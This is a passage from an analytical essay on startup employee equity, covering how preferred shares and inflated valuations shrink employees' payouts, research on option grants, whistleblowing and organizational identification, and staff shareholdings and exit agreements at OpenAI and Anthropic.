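| $1 billion | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $825,000 |

In the $100 million sale, the investors' preference costs her only $44,000. She loses the other $400,000 because the company sells for a fifth of the valuation at which investors bought in. Preferences reduce employees' payouts more when a company has raised a lot of money relative to its sale price. If earlier investors had also put in $40 million for 20% of the company on the same terms, she would receive only about $14,000. Gornall and Strebulaev calculate that common shareholders of Wish, an online retailer with a headline valuation of $3.7 billion, would have received nothing in a sale for $750 million.

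Employees also need to account for dilution, the fall in their percentage stake when the company issues new shares. Suppose an employee has options on 0.1% of a company. If the company twice issues new shares that give investors a fifth of it, her 0.1% becomes 0.064%. This does not necessarily make her poorer, because the company receives cash for the new shares. But if she still expects 0.1% of the final sale price, she overestimates her payout by more than 50%.

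### How far headline valuations exceed fair value

Gornall and Strebulaev estimated the fair value of 135 American startups with headline valuations above $1 billion, using the financial terms in their legal filings. They assumed that the newest investors had paid a fair price for their shares and the special rights attached to them. They modeled how each company's value might change before a sale or listing and calculated what each class of shares would receive in each case. They then found the starting company value at which the new shares were worth what the investors had paid.

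In their basic example, investors pay $100 million for ordinary preferred shares at a headline valuation of $1 billion, but the fair value is $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. It is 56% too high if the investors are also guaranteed their money back in a listing, and 94% too high if they are instead promised twice their money in a sale.

Across the 135 companies, headline valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double it. At fair value, 65 of the companies, almost half, were worth less than $1 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev found that common shares were overvalued by 56%. At that rate, if an employee values her shares at the price the latest investors paid, each dollar she counts is worth about 64 cents.

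A headline valuation can rise while the company loses value. In August 2008, after several failed launches, the rocket company SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36% above its previous one. It promised the new investors twice their money back, and its fair value had fallen by 67%, according to the model.

These estimates assume that the newest investors paid a fair price. If those investors were too optimistic, employees' shares are worth even less. In a survey that Gornall and Strebulaev cite, 91% of venture capitalists thought billion-dollar startups were overvalued. The gap also varies a lot between companies. For Airbnb in 2017, the model gives a value of $27.6 billion, compared with a headline valuation of $30 billion (Savchuk, 2020, *A new online calculator estimates the true value of stock*).

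Employees can make this mistake without being optimistic about the company's future, because they may not know that investors own a different kind of share. Savchuk describes a student of Strebulaev's who had worked at a successful startup and been led to believe that her options were worth $50,000, but who got nothing when the company went public.

### What employees know about their grants

Many startup employees don't have the figures they would need to estimate even roughly what their options are worth. An offer letter typically gives a number of options but not the company's total number of shares. In a 2021 survey of Israeli startup employees that Cable cites, 66% didn't know what percentage of the company their options represented, and only 43% had negotiated the size of their grant.

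A dollar figure can be just as misleading. Carta's *Startup Equity Is Not Cash and AI Bubble Makes It Worse* warns that high valuations let companies impress applicants with large sums. It presents an engineer's offer from a company valued at $60 million first as "$26,000" of equity a year and then as 15,000 options, or 0.054% of the company, over four years. Carta recommends the second version. At the $60 million valuation, 0.054% of the company is worth $32,400, or about $8,100 a year rather than $26,000, even before subtracting the exercise price.

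In *Equity illusions*, Aran and Murciano-Goroff (2025) surveyed employees about startup equity and tested how much cash pay they would give up for it. Using regressions and machine learning, they found that employees often responded to economically irrelevant details and misread information that affected the equity's value.

Harvard Business Review's *When It Comes to Compensation, More Equity Isn't Always Better* (2023) reports that participants were willing to give up more cash for a larger number of shares, even when the underlying value was the same. For example, a grant of 10,000 shares in a company with 10 million is worth the same as 100,000 shares in an otherwise identical company with 100 million, because both are 0.1%. A company can therefore make its offers look more generous at no cost by dividing its equity into more shares. For an applicant who knows nothing else, the number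 of shares is a very poor hint of the size of the stake, because companies choose how many shares to create.

Only 18.3% of the participants understood that venture capitalists typically own convertible preferred stock. The rest would have had no reason to expect the result of the $100 million sale above.

People can be more careless when choosing between job offers in a survey than when choosing a real job, so the study may exaggerate how much salary they would give up. But the Israeli survey asked employees about grants they already had, and most of them didn't know their percentage either.

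### Why optimists may choose startups

The employees who are most optimistic about a company's equity are the most likely to accept it as pay. Suppose a company could sell a package of options to investors for $40,000. One applicant thinks it is worth $60,000, and a more cautious applicant thinks it is worth $20,000. If the company offers the package in place of $50,000 of salary, only the first applicant accepts. She believes she has gained $10,000, while the company has saved $10,000 at her expense. Economists call this sorting, and it can leave a startup with an optimistic workforce even if people in general are not too optimistic about startups.

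In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2004) tested this idea against the usual explanation that options make people work harder. They used a survey from 2000 of listed and private companies that gave options to most of their employees. For 216 of these companies, they compared a middle manager's actual pay with an all-cash package that would have cost the company the same.

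A manager who expected the stock to rise by 10% a year would have preferred cash to options at three of the four companies examined in detail, even if the manager was fairly tolerant of risk. Risk tolerance alone therefore doesn't explain the grants. A somewhat risk-averse manager who expected the stock to rise by 25% a year would have preferred the options at 205 of the 216 companies.

Incentives are a poor explanation for the option grants because one middle manager has so little effect on the share price. At the largest of the four companies, options would have been worthwhile as an incentive only if they led the manager to produce an extra $63,500 a year through effort that cost the manager about two cents. An employer could surely get such easy work done more cheaply.

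These calculations show that optimism could explain the grants, but not that employees were optimistic. Oyer and Schaefer found that employers' desire to retain employees could also explain the grants. When an industry booms, its employees get better outside offers, but their unexercised options also become more valuable, so they would give up more by leaving.

An expectation of 25% a year was less extreme at the time than it seems now, since these companies' shares had risen even faster in 1999. But it is 15 points above the ordinary return that Oyer and Schaefer assumed. In the study of employee stock purchase plans described earlier, the companies with the heaviest employee buying beat the average by only about 4.5 points. Any employees who expected 25% were therefore probably extrapolating from past gains rather than using private information.

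Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter's *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation* (2007) points out, against the sorting argument, that an optimist at a listed company can take a cash salary and buy the stock through a broker. In the example above, she wouldn't give up $50,000 for something she could buy for $40,000. Even with optimistic employees, a listed company therefore profits from paying in equity only if its stock is overvalued or if employees prefer its options to anything they can buy on the market.

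Bergman and Jenter looked at changes in employees' optimism and found that companies gave rank-and-file employees more options when those employees were likely to be too optimistic, such as after the stock had done well. Oyer and Schaefer instead emphasize that some people are more optimistic than others. They give other reasons for a company to pay optimists in options, including a small tax advantage and the possibility that optimists are more productive.

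The two studies' findings on cash also conflict. In Oyer and Schaefer's random sample of listed companies, 62% of those with broad option plans had positive cash flow, compared with 93% of the others. This fits the common belief that companies use options to save cash. But in an early version of their study, which Oyer and Schaefer cite, Bergman and Jenter found that companies with more cash made larger grants, and they found no link between grants and financial distress. Differences between the samples may explain part of the conflict, since the companies with broad plans in Oyer and Schaefer's sample were small. Either way, a shortage of cash doesn't fully explain why companies grant options, because employees are a cheap source of money only if they accept a lower return than investors would. Since employees bear more risk, they would normally accept a lower return only if they were more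 optimistic than investors.

Bergman and Jenter's objection is much weaker for startups, because an applicant usually can't buy a private company's stock except by working there. The company can therefore charge her more for it than investors would pay. In *Startup options v. cash*, the software engineer Dan Luu suggests that startups may prefer options because employees are less likely to notice a poor option grant than a low salary. He argues that if a startup sold its employees' options to investors instead, it usually wouldn't raise enough to pay competitive salaries.

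Cable reviews studies of startup pay, and their results are mixed. People who worked at Danish startups earned less over ten years than similar people at established companies. Americans with doctorates accepted lower cash pay at startups, and the researchers doubted that equity made up the difference. But another American study found that young employees earned more at new companies than at old ones. Some people accept less because they enjoy the work or expect to learn from it, so lower pay doesn't prove that employees overvalued their options.

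### Employees who value options too little

*Employees' Attitudes Toward Equity-Based Compensation* describes a field study of people who had received equity but had no financial education. They had trouble estimating the value of stock options and usually valued them below the result of the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to price an option for an investor who can trade freely.

An employee who values an option below its formula value may be right, because the employee can't sell it or easily diversify away its risk. Meulbroek's earlier calculation suggests that managers with all their wealth in a fast-growing internet company should value their options at about 53% of the market price. If such a manager thinks an option with a formula value of $10,000 is worth $8,000, the estimate is still $2,700 too high. The participants' answers also shifted with irrelevant numbers they had just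 seen, so many of them probably had no firm opinion.

Employees also tend to exercise options early. At the listed companies in Oyer and Schaefer's survey, employees exercised about a quarter of their options as soon as they could and 77% within two years of that date, although options commonly last ten years. Employees who were sure the price would keep rising would have waited.

This is good evidence against extreme optimism at those companies. But an optimistic employee may still need money for a house or want to reduce her risk. We can also learn little from it about startups, where exercising has almost the opposite meaning. An employee of a listed company can exercise and sell the shares the same day, while a startup employee who exercises usually has to put her own savings into shares she can't sell.

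Employees' interest in equity also changes with the market. In Carta's *New attitudes toward equity are changing the compensation equation*, a pay consultant says employees have become less interested in equity and that "cash is what matters most again." One consultant's impression is weak evidence, but it fits Bergman and Jenter's finding that good returns make employees more interested in equity.

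### Whether competition protects uninformed employees

Cable accepts that most startup employees are uninformed but argues that competition for talent protects them. Companies use the same option contract for nearly everyone, so if a well-informed minority insists on better terms, their colleagues benefit too. Companies also care about their reputations. The games company Zynga was widely criticized after reports that, before its stock market listing, it told some employees to give back part of their equity or lose their jobs.

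Companies may also treat employees better than their option contracts require. One standard plan lets the board cancel options without payment when another company buys the startup, but by custom the buyer at least pays employees the profit on options they have already earned. Cable argues that companies follow such customs because they will need to hire again.

His main evidence is that startups changed how they pay employees as they began staying private longer. They set up programs that let employees sell some shares early, and many replaced options with restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise to give an employee a share, with no exercise price, once the employee has worked long enough and the company has gone public or been acquired. If the share price falls from $10 to $9.90, an option with a $10 exercise price is not worth exercising, but an RSU still delivers a share worth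 $9.90. On average, startups switch to RSUs about five and a half years after incorporation, at a valuation of about $1.05 billion.

The switch to RSUs also suggests that many employees at mature startups either aren't sure the share price will rise by more than a third or have never compared RSUs with options. Cable mentions that a company might treat 10,000 options as equivalent to 2,500 shares. If the exercise price and the current share price are both $10, the options pay more once the share price passes $13.33, so an employee who was sure the price would rise further than that should object to the switch.

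Companies had their own reasons to change, though. Facebook, which started the trend in 2008, probably wanted to avoid having to follow the rules for public companies, as Cable acknowledges. The theory of the informed minority is also hard to test. In one model of consumer contracts that he cites, the share of consumers who must be informed for the terms to improve could be anywhere from 1% to 90%.

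Cable also points out that talented people keep joining startups despite the industry's ups and downs. But the sorting argument predicts the same thing if startups attract a steady supply of optimists, so this can't show that employees get a good deal.

The informed minority can improve the standard terms for everyone, but it protects other employees least on the size of the grant, which employees usually negotiate individually. An applicant who knows to ask for 0.2% instead of 0.1% does nothing for a colleague who never asks what her percentage is. Competition among employers also can't correct an employee's forecast of how her company will do. She may get an excellent contract and still lose by giving up too much salary for shares in a company that fails.

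## Employee options, identification and silence about misconduct

Employees who own stock or options in their company can lose money if its misconduct becomes public and the share price falls. They may also feel attached to the company or fear for their jobs. When nobody inside a company complains about misconduct, employees may not have noticed it, may have judged it minor, or may have known it was serious and kept quiet.

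Suppose a software company reports sales before its customers have agreed to pay, and three employees say nothing. The first, an accountant, never sees the contracts. The second, also an accountant, sees them but thinks the dates hardly matter because the customers will sign next week. The third knows the accounts are false but has options that would be worthless if investors found out. Their silence looks the same from outside, but a reward for reporting fraud would probably influence only the third. Showing the first accountant the contracts might be enough, while the other accountant needs a second opinion.

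### Option grants at companies that misreported

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, tested whether companies give ordinary employees more options while misstating their accounts. They used 784 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2011 that alleged misreporting at 663 companies. Their control group was every other company in a large database of executive pay. The table shows the average grants reported in Posner's (2016) summary for the law firm Cooley.

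| Companies | Options granted to rank-and-file employees, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| No alleged misreporting | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies, before it began | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, while it lasted | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| While it lasted, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| While it lasted, where no employee did | 2.44% |

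While misreporting, companies granted about 50% more options than the control group did. But of the 0.87 percentage point gap between the two groups, 0.55 points existed before the misreporting began, and grants rose by only 0.32 points once it started. Much of the gap may therefore exist only because companies that rely heavily on options are more likely to misreport. Call and colleagues also found that companies with an arrogant culture were more likely both to misreport and to pay in stock, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). Such a culture could discourage complaints even if options had no effect.

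The comparison between misreporting companies with and without a whistleblower is more relevant to silence. Companies without one granted 78% more options, and their employees already held options on 6.14% of the shares, compared with 3.47% at companies with one. The average grants in both groups are below the 2.49% average for all misreporting companies, which is impossible if the three figures cover the same companies and weight them the same way. The whistleblowing comparison must therefore use a different sample or averaging method, so the exact size of the difference between the groups is uncertain.

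Call and colleagues think managers grant options partly to discourage whistleblowing, but they call their evidence "circumstantial" because they can't observe why employees stayed quiet. In a published discussion of the study, Sloan (2016) agreed and found the results puzzling in several respects.

There are other plausible explanations. False accounts raise the share price, and earlier work by Bergman and Jenter suggests that employees value options more highly after the stock has done well. A misreporting company could therefore save on salaries by paying in options, even if its managers never thought about whistleblowers. Until the mid-2000s, US companies could also leave most option grants out of their reported costs, which would appeal to managers who wanted to inflate profits. Company size could also affect the whistleblowing averages, because large companies usually grant a smaller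 fraction of their shares and have more employees who might report misconduct.

However, the sample probably understates any silencing effect because it contains only misreporting that came to light. If options kept employees so quiet that nobody discovered the fraud, the company is missing from the sample or, worse, is in the control group.

Even if options reduce complaints, the study can't show how, because three explanations would produce the same averages. Employees with many options may stay silent to protect them. The sorting argument from the previous section suggests that generous option grants also attract optimists, who may be slower to suspect fraud or quicker to excuse it.

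Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, studied what employees do rather than what they report. When companies increased employees' options, they also managed their earnings more, through business decisions such as cutting spending to reach a profit target, not through accounting adjustments. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company more closely, and neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained it. Many such decisions are legal, so this is weak evidence about fraud, but it suggests that options can influence employees' conduct as well as what they say about it.

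### Who exposes large frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) examines how frauds at large US companies came to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales collected 216 cases from 1996 to 2004 and read about 800 news articles on each. They credited whoever first set in motion the events that exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins.

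In 64 of the cases, the company's own management or board revealed the fraud. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, auditors 10.5% and the US securities regulator 6.6%. The employees' share may be higher, since some could have secretly tipped off the journalists or investors whom the researchers credited.

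Still, 17% is low for the people with the best access to information. Dyck and colleagues argue that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. If so, employees knew about most of the frauds in the sample and didn't expose them. But the researchers didn't measure how many employees knew, or how many of those thought the matter was serious.

Employees had good reason to stay silent. In 37% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower remained anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. One who reported fraud at the hospital company Quorum lived in five towns over the next ten years.

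There were fewer than 20 named whistleblowers, and some had unusual histories. HealthSouth's Weston Smith, for example, was sentenced to 27 months in prison. Others were suing over their dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues couldn't always tell whether the company had fired them for speaking up or they had spoken up because it fired them. NYU's *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, based on a larger sample of people who reported fraud against the government, also found substantial financial costs. Rank-and-file employees bore most of these costs, while middle and senior managers lost little.

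### Evidence that some employees knew and kept quiet

The best evidence that employees deliberately stay silent about fraud is that they expose it more often where they can be rewarded for doing so. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can sue and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The law matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample (7 of 17), but only 14% of the frauds in other industries (19 of 135).

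A reward doesn't make a fraud more serious, and employees usually come across the evidence in the course of their work. The simplest explanation for the gap is therefore that many employees in other industries knew about serious fraud but thought reporting it would do them too much harm. Dyck and colleagues found that neither regulation nor flatter management structures explained the difference. The rewards also didn't seem to attract baseless complaints, since a smaller proportion of shareholder lawsuits ended in dismissal or a small settlement in healthcare than in other industries.

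However, seven cases are few, and a reward may also lead employees to look harder for fraud. The 41% is a share of all exposed frauds, so it would also be higher if other groups were worse at finding fraud in healthcare. Short sellers exposed none of the 17 healthcare frauds.

The rewards are also less generous than the famous cases suggest. Three settled cases in the sample brought rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but according to the NYU summary, someone reporting under this law can expect about $140,000. Legal protection alone seems to have had little effect. Employees exposed 18% of the frauds that ended before Congress strengthened whistleblower protection in 2002, and 13% of those that ended afterward.

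### How much options could add to the cost of speaking up

Options are probably a minor reason for silence for most employees. At three quarters of the companies Dyck and colleagues studied, employees' option holdings averaged less than about $6,700 per person. Even if exposing a fraud made those options worthless, most employees would lose much less than they would by losing their job, so those who expect to be fired for speaking up already have a stronger reason to stay quiet.

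Averages can hide large differences between employees, though. An assistant treasurer who knows the accounts are false may have a hundred times as many options as a warehouse worker who knows nothing about it. If options buy silence, they are most likely to do so among the well-paid staff who can see the evidence. Dyck and colleagues also tested whether employees with large option holdings acted more like watchful shareholders, and found no sign that they did.

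When employees can sell their stock also matters, since they may have more reason to stay silent if they can sell soon. Suppose a fraud has a 30% chance of coming to light in any year. An employee who can sell in a month has a 97% chance of selling before that happens, so she will very likely keep her gain if she stays silent. An employee who must wait five years has only a 17% chance, so she will probably lose the money whether or not she speaks.

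Experiments give it mixed support. In a draft of *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson cite a supporting experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman, in which people with unrestricted stock were less willing to report wrongdoing than people with restricted stock. In their own experiment, Scheetz and colleagues told 211 participants about a fraud. They varied whether the participants' options would become exercisable soon or much later, and whether the share price was above or below the exercise price.

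Among participants who could exercise their options soon, those whose options were already profitable were more willing to report than those whose options were not. Among participants who had to wait, those with profitable options were less willing to report. If profitable options simply bought silence, they would have reduced willingness to report in both groups.

Scheetz and colleagues suggest that employees with valuable options may report fraud to stop the damage to their company. They also found that half of the participants who held stock options said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud, which is illegal insider trading. Some may instead have planned to sell first and report afterwards.

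All the participants knew about the fraud, so failure to notice it can't explain their answers. This makes the experiment a better test of deliberate silence than a comparison of companies. But people may be braver in a questionnaire than at work, and some may have been unwilling to report the fraud because they thought it was minor. An employer can also tie equity to silence more directly, by contract, as OpenAI did in the exit agreements that the next section covers.

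### What organizational identification means

Employees may also defend their company because they think of it as part of themselves. Organizational identification is the degree to which people define themselves by their membership in an organization. People who identify strongly with their company take criticism of it as a personal insult and say "we" when talking about it.

Researchers usually measure identification by asking employees how far they agree with a set of statements and averaging the answers. The psychologists Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth published one of the most widely used questionnaires in 1992. In *Organizational identification*, Caputo, Gatti and colleagues (2024) tested an Italian version on 1,505 nurses.

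Identification with an employer involves both beliefs and feelings. An engineer might consider her company central to who she is but feel ashamed of it. *Cognitive and Affective Identification* separates the two and finds that feelings help predict commitment and helpful behavior at work after accounting for beliefs. A questionnaire that asks only whether employees see themselves as members could therefore miss much of what leads them to protect the company.

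Identification also differs from loyalty as earlier sections used the word, because someone can identify strongly with a company without owning any of its shares.

### Wrongdoing that benefits the employer

In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) studied whether employees who identify with their organization are more willing to do wrong on its behalf, such as by lying to customers, selling unsafe products or shredding documents. This differs from theft or sabotage because the employee means to help the company.

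*Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, from BYU News, reports that researchers expected employees' identification with their company to be enough to predict misconduct on its behalf. But in anonymous surveys of hundreds of workers, identification predicted such misconduct only among people who also believed strongly in reciprocity, the idea that one should return a favor.

For example, two sales managers may both be proud of their company, but one thinks that good treatment calls for something in return, while the other sees salary only as payment for work. The results suggest that pride makes only the first manager more likely to engage in misconduct.

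Pendleton and Robinson found a similar pattern, in which the amount of stock employees held was associated with reciprocity but not with commitment. If employees see a generous equity grant as a gift, gratitude as well as financial interest might discourage them from complaining, though neither study tested this.

Many later studies, taken together, show a weak link between identification and unethical behavior for the employer. In *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (2023), Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi pooled 31 samples with 8,861 people and found an average correlation of 0.19. At that strength, about 56% of employees with above-average identification would also be above average in such behavior, compared with 44% of the rest. The link did not vary significantly with how long employees had worked for the organization.

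Self-interest seems to matter more than wanting to help the employer. The most informative later review, *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), by Steele, Rees and Berry, tested both motives by comparing the behavior's correlations with selfish traits and attitudes and with ones that reflect concern for others. The average correlation was 0.33 for the selfish ones and 0.09 for the unselfish ones.

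Part of that gap may come from the questionnaires. Someone willing to admit selfish motives is probably also willing to admit misconduct, which would raise the correlation between the two. But the result makes it doubtful that devotion to the company is the main cause. Many acts that help an employer also help the employee earn a bonus or promotion, or raise the value of the employee's options.

Some of this research is relevant to employees who see a problem and judge it minor. Psychologists use the term moral disengagement for the ways people persuade themselves that a harmful act is acceptable, for instance because everyone does it. Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, combined 67 samples and found that moral disengagement and identification with the employer were both associated with more misconduct on the employer's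 behalf.

A still larger review, *A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour* (2026), covers 410 studies. It links attraction to the organization with misconduct mainly through identification, and stress at work with misconduct mainly through moral disengagement. If that is right, employees under pressure may excuse their company's conduct without being fond of the company. However, surveys can't easily show whether the excuses or the misconduct came first, because people may also make excuses afterward.

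In these surveys, employees answer questions about their own conduct, such as shredding documents for the company, so none of the surveys can detect employees who fail to notice misconduct. The surveys are also only indirect evidence about whether employees would report a colleague or a manager.

### Committed employees who speak up

Identification could also make employees more likely to report wrongdoing, because fraud threatens something they care about. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, another meta-analysis, found that employees who identify more strongly with their employer speak up more at work. The strength of the link depended on how researchers measured it. "Voice" here mostly means offering ideas and raising concerns. Suggesting a better delivery schedule takes much less courage than accusing the finance director of fraud, so this is only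 modest evidence that committed employees report misconduct.

Committed employees may also prefer to complain internally, where they can fix the problem without damaging the company. Watkins took her concerns about Enron to its chairman. If an internal complaint succeeds early enough, there may be no scandal, no fall in the share price and no lawsuit. The case then never enters the samples that Call et al. and Dyck et al. used, so these studies could make committed employees look more passive than they are.

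The two groups of findings may be compatible, because the same attachment could lead an employee to warn her manager about a fault and then deny it to a journalist. She would count as silent in a measure of public complaints but as outspoken in a measure of voice.

### Judging a hazard at work

Silence about a physical danger raises the same questions as silence about fraud. George Galatis, one of the whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' sample, was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran nuclear power stations. After he raised concerns about safety standards, *Time* put him on its cover, but his co-workers shunned him, and he later said he wouldn't do it again. Their hostility doesn't show what they thought of the danger. They may not have noticed it, they may have thought Galatis was exaggerating, or they may have agreed with him but feared for their jobs.

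Suppose the employees of a chemical plant rate it as safer than the people living nearby do. This could have at least four explanations. The employees may know more about the safety equipment. Years without an accident may have dulled their fear (habituation). People who worried about the plant may never have applied to work there, or may have left. Or employees may identify with the company and resist the thought that it is dangerous.

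Selection alone can produce a large gap. Suppose half the people in a town put the chance of a serious accident at the local plant at 1% a year and the other half at 3%, for an average of 2%. If the plant offers everyone a job, and 80% of the less worried half accept but only 20% of the more worried half do, the average estimate among its employees is 1.4%. No employee has learned anything or changed their mind, and the true chance could still be 3%.

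The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Explanation | Rating on the first day | Change over the years | Rating of an identical plant owned by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real knowledge | Same as the neighbors' | Up or down, depending on what the employee learns | Same as their own plant |
| Habituation | Same as the neighbors' | Less worried after each quiet year | Same, if they see the plants as alike |
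| Selection | Already less worried | None for any one employee | Same as their own plant |
| Identification | Same as the neighbors' | Less worried as attachment grows | More dangerous than their own plant |

A single survey of employees and neighbors can't separate these explanations, and neither can a comparison of new employees with long-serving ones. If worried employees leave sooner, the long-serving ones will be less worried on average even if nobody's opinion has changed. A researcher would have to survey the same people before they started work and again several years later, including those who had left.

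Asking employees to judge the same danger at their own plant and at a rival's is a useful test of identification, because only the owner differs. Vanguard's survey of retirement savers made a similar comparison and found that employees rated their own employer's stock as safer than any other single company's. Familiarity may explain that result as well as identification does, so a fair test would need employees who knew both plants well, such as contractors' staff who had worked at each.

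If employees understand the hazards, the parts of the plant that they rate as most dangerous should have the most leaks and near misses. Employees could pass this test and still underestimate the danger of the plant as a whole, just as Google's traders could recognize a failing project while overestimating most projects' chances of success.

To find out why employees hadn't complained, a researcher could start with a fault that inspectors had already confirmed. She would first ask employees what problems they had noticed in that part of the plant, without describing the fault. She would then describe it to them and to outside engineers, and ask both groups how serious it was. Finally, she would compare employees' anonymous answers with what they had reported to the company under their own names. Employees who had noticed the fault and considered it serious, but had never reported it, had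 kept quiet.

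## Staff shareholdings at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, pay their staff partly in equity. Its value has risen so fast that for many employees it is probably worth more than everything else they own. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, while OpenAI is still private. Both companies have limited when staff may sell, so the size of a holding is often a poor measure of what its owner thinks of the company.

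### OpenAI's tender offers

OpenAI's employees have sold shares mainly through tender offers. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports at least eight such sales in five years, which paid employees more than $9 billion. Most of that came from one sale in October 2025, when current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion.

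Few startup employees get such a chance to sell shares. According to Carta figures also cited in Wilson's article, staff at private companies sold about $1.7 billion in shares in all of 2025, a total that evidently excludes OpenAI.

OpenAI reportedly allowed more than $10 billion in share sales in October 2025, and employees left about a third of that limit unused. Some must have kept shares they could have sold.

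In June 2026 OpenAI filed draft papers for a stock market listing and began planning another tender offer, at a valuation of $730 billion. The listing has since been delayed, and Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a late-October newsletter, that it was expected in 2027.

### The letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned that week. When he was dismissed, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the early 2023 valuation. The crisis put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

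Employees with equity therefore had a financial reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman. But Microsoft had offered to match their pay, colleagues could see who had signed, and many employees believed that the board had acted badly. Many signatories had joined within the past year and would have had little or nothing to sell.

Comparing the signing rates of employees who had a lot of equity to sell and employees who had none would do little to separate these motives, because over 90% of staff signed and the two groups' rates could hardly differ much. The letter is poor evidence about either the staff's financial interest or their stated view, because the two pointed the same way.

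### The exit agreements

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements is more informative because employees' financial interests conflicted with their wish to speak. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company's documents also let it exclude people from tender offers, a threat almost as serious when there is no other market for the shares.

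Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, and expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million as a result. He estimated that this was about 85% of his family's wealth.

After the report, Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel their equity. Kokotajlo kept his equity, though he had expected to lose it when he made his decision.

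Kokotajlo's case shows that speaking out can cost employees more when their wealth is concentrated in their employer's stock. If the family had held only 5% of its wealth in OpenAI, the same refusal would have cost them only that 5%. The case also shows why outsiders could learn little from the silence of other former employees. Some may have had no complaint, while others had one but were bound by a contract that forbade them to disclose its existence.

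### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic first bought back shares from employees in May 2025, after investors valued it at $58 billion. It arranged another sale in early 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, and many employees reportedly kept their shares. By August, the company was considering letting existing shareholders sell in its IPO, combined with longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

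Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, confirms that existing holders would sell shares alongside the company. It also describes a Class E stock for employees, which has limited voting rights and no economic rights, so it adds nothing to their wealth.

The offer price was $83 a share. The stock fell below it within a week and then rose steeply.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's share price |
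|---|---|
| 19 November, first day of trading | Opened at $111.50, closed 17% above the offer price, at about $97 |
| 20 November | Closed at $88.30 |
| 24 November | Fell as low as $75.61, closed at $81.91 |
| 3 December | Closed at $121.04 |
| 4 December | Reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 in the morning |

The prices for 24 November come from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), and the close on 3 December comes from MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The latest price comes from *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

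Company valuations are harder to compare than share prices. News reports put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share and at only $1.58 trillion at $121.04, so they must have used different share counts. The higher count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and lenders but not yet issued.

### What Anthropic's staff hold and may sell

At the offer price, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its stock, or about $44 million each, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*. At $114.44 a share, the average would be about $60 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after Anthropic reports its earnings for 2026.

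MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports from the final prospectus that directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. If that was 10% of the group's stock, the group owned about 3.15 billion shares, worth $261 billion at the offer price. The estimate of $232 billion for current employees is therefore plausible, and it probably excludes the seven co-founders, who have about $139 billion between them.

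Another 1.3 billion shares become available for sale in four steps between 15 December and 2 February. Most of them presumably belong to investors, since employees must wait for the earnings report. More shares then become available roughly every two weeks after each report, until holders can sell everything.

Two of the founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering, as Dina reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026). The sales are weak evidence that they doubt the company's prospects, because each sold only about 1.4% of a holding worth roughly $19.9 billion.

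### How much of the holding is a choice

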